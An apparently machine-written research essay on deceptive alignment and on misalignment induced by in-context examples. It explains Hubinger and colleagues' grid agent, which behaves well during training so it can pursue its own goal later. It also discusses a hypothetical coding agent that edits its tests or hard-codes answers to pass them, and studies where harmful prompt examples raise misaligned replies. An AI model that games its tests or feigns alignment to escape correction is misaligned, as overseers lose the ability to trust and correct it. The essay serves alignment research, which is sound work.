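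In the 2020 discussion, Shah asked whether Demski now also expected alignment problems to appear in real systems well before any system was powerful enough to take over the world. Others discussed whether people who saw such problems would understand and fix the cause or just patch the symptoms. One participant guessed there was an 85% chance that the problems would be extremely difficult, meaning that nobody could solve them within about 40 years. Another put the chance of no problems, or of problems people could fix in that time, at about 90%. Both said they were making up their numbers, but a gap that size matters far more than a rise from 20% to 27%.

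### The conditions for deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with an agent on a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Training can modify the agent only after each of the first two runs. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the remaining three. An agent that knows this will therefore go to A until training ends.

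This agent meets all three of the paper's conditions for deceptive alignment, while the least-squares learner meets none. The conditions are that the system has an objective that extends across parameter updates, models the fact that it is being selected, and expects the threat of modification to end.

The least-squares learner's objective lasts only as long as the current prompt. Training changes the weights after the network has made its predictions, so the change can't affect the error on those predictions. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system without a lasting objective has no incentive to influence parameter updates and will pursue its own objective all the time. The least-squares learner therefore uses an outdated penalty or fits false pairs whenever a prompt allows it. If the training data include such prompts, the mistakes raise the loss and training can correct them.

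The learner also has no model of being selected. Its input is a list of numbers, none of which refer to training. The ridge penalty slightly complicates this because it carries information from training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an advanced system might examine its own expectations about tasks and infer that something had shaped it. But the least-squares learner only uses the penalty in a calculation and can't infer where its value came from.

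The least-squares learner only predicts the next number and has no representation of modification, so it can't expect the threat of modification to end either. A system could meet this condition even if it were wrong about when training would end, because the condition concerns what the system believes. A larger or more accurate version of the learner would fail all three conditions for the same reasons.

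Large language models, by contrast, train on text that contains plenty of information about how developers train AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts technology stocks. Its developers might supply data on current AI research to improve the forecasts, and the system might learn about its own situation from that data. In-context learning makes this easier because a model can learn from its prompt whether it is still in training.

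Such knowledge doesn't give a model a lasting objective. Hubinger and colleagues think a model would most plausibly acquire one from training that requires it, for instance because actions in one episode permanently affect later ones. They also single out systems that carry information between episodes, since such a system could work out the base objective faster than training corrects the system's own objective. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions has a simple form of this memory. But calling it deceptive would still require evidence about its objective, which the regression experiments don't provide.

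### Behavior acquired after training

Learning from context could cause trouble even in a model with no goal of its own, because it continues after developers have finished training and testing. A safety test shows only how a model behaves on the prompts it includes. If a user later supplies a hundred new examples, the model may behave differently even though its weights haven't changed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* makes this point without assuming any inner objective. As long as nobody understands how in-context learning works, it is hard to predict what a model will learn in deployment, including dangerous abilities or ways around its safeguards.

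The survey also discusses possible limits on what a prompt can make a model do. It cites a proof by Petrov and colleagues that a relatively small transformer can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. If real models had this property, developers might be unable to use fine-tuning to rule out harmful behavior. However, the proof relies on specially constructed weights, and it is unknown whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

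### Misalignment from examples in a prompt

Experiments since 2025 have tested the risk more directly. They build on emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, Afonin and colleagues reported that harmful examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights. They attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that it was stronger when the model was instructed to prioritize the context.

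*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the harmful text itself or its presentation in the prompt causes this. The researchers took eight answers that gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented the answers as earlier responses to users, followed by a space for the next response, and the other presented them as excerpts from documents. The researchers then asked 64 questions from an established test of broad misalignment and had another model score the replies. They repeated this with ten different sets of answers for each topic.

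With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the document version produced misaligned replies less than 1% of the time. The rate was 30.0 percentage points higher when the financial advice appeared as earlier responses, and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice. When the researchers kept only the 35 questions furthest from topics such as money, physical danger and medicine, the rates for earlier responses were still 28.6% and 31.4%. One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. When the harmful advice appeared as earlier responses, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. With the document version, it recommended learning the language gradually and building a community.

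Further tests showed that the model didn't just copy any pattern of questions and answers:

- When a label described the financial examples as negative examples or as other people's cases, they had no effect.

- When the prompt listed the answers as a log of past responses, the rate was 3.9%. An explicit instruction to continue in the same style raised it to 52.3%. With documents, the same instruction raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%.

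- The instruction had no such effect when the documents contained safe advice of the same length.

The sequence models fitted false pairs because their training had given them no way to recognize that the pairs were false. Gemini's response, by contrast, depended on the purpose the prompt gave for the examples. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would predict much of this pattern, because following an example is harmful only when the example is. The financial examples also had the largest effect when there were only two to eight of them, and the model refused more often when there were more. The experiments don't identify the mechanism, but none of these results requires an optimizer that fits the examples, let alone a harmful goal in the weights.

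The effect also varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 often continued harmful financial advice when it appeared in its own earlier messages (35.2%), but hardly ever when it came from a software tool (below 2%). Gemini often continued it in both cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between earlier responses and documents. The Gemini figures therefore don't show a general property of in-context learning.

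*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a more exact account of a related effect. Its main experiments gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, agreeing or disagreeing with statements. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new statement as that persona would. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the model starts with a low probability for the persona and each example adds evidence for it, with diminishing returns. In simplified form,

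log odds after N examples = initial log odds + cN^(1−α)

where c measures the strength of the evidence and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less. With invented values of −4 for the initial log odds and 0.5 for both c and α, the probability is 2% with no examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 64 and 84% after 128. Steering the activations toward the persona shifts the starting point. If it added 2 to the log odds, 16 examples would be enough to reach 50%.

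A model of this form predicted the language model's probabilities on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98. It explains how a small increase in examples can suddenly change behavior without any inner goal. But the new statements tested the same persona as the examples, so the experiment doesn't explain why advice about money affects answers about loneliness.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distinguish misalignment caused by prompts from misalignment caused by fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned several open models on harmful data and tested them on 822 questions. The more a question resembled the training data in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Prompted personas showed no such trend.

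Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment from fine-tuning is predictable generalization from the training data, not a wholesale switch to an evil persona. This also counts somewhat against the model having a stable harmful goal, since we would expect a model with such a goal to pursue it whenever it had the opportunity. But the evidence is imperfect, because they averaged scores over groups of similar questions, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.6).

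A prompt can also bring out behavior that a model learned in training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when researchers put coding-related text before the question. A tester who saw only the prompt and the answer might think the model had learned the behavior from the context. Giving the same prompt to the original GPT-4o would help the tester check this.

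### Misbehavior and inner objectives

The same caution applies to deployed agents. Suppose a coding agent is told to make a program pass its tests, and it edits the tests instead of fixing the program. An observer could describe its objective as passing the tests by any means. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is only a behavioral objective, and the agent may have no mesa-objective.

At least three explanations fit the agent's behavior. It might be copying shortcuts from earlier in its context, following a habit from training of editing any file that blocks its progress, or searching for ways to make the tests pass. Changing the situation could help show which explanation is right.

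| Explanation | If someone removes the earlier shortcuts | If someone makes the tests read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from the context | The behavior stops | The agent has no obvious alternative |
| A habit from training | The behavior continues | The agent keeps trying to edit, or gives up |
| A search for ways to pass | The behavior continues | The agent finds another trick, such as hard-coding the expected answers |

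If the agent kept finding new tricks as people blocked the old ones, it would seem more likely that the agent was running a search. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer's behavior to look more like a coherent attempt to move the world in one direction. This wouldn't be proof, because training could have taught the agent many separate tricks. Finding candidate plans in the agent's activations and changing them, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent, would be stronger evidence. Even then, the agent's objective might be the one in its instructions, taken too literally. The problem would then be the instructions, not a goal that training had added.

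An agent can do the same damage whichever explanation is right, but the remedies differ. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 40% to 56% of Gemini's replies were misaligned, depending on the attack and topic. When a system message told Gemini to treat the harmful text as untrusted evidence, none of its 105 replies for each combination of attack and topic were misaligned. We would have much less reason to expect such a message to work against an objective in the weights.
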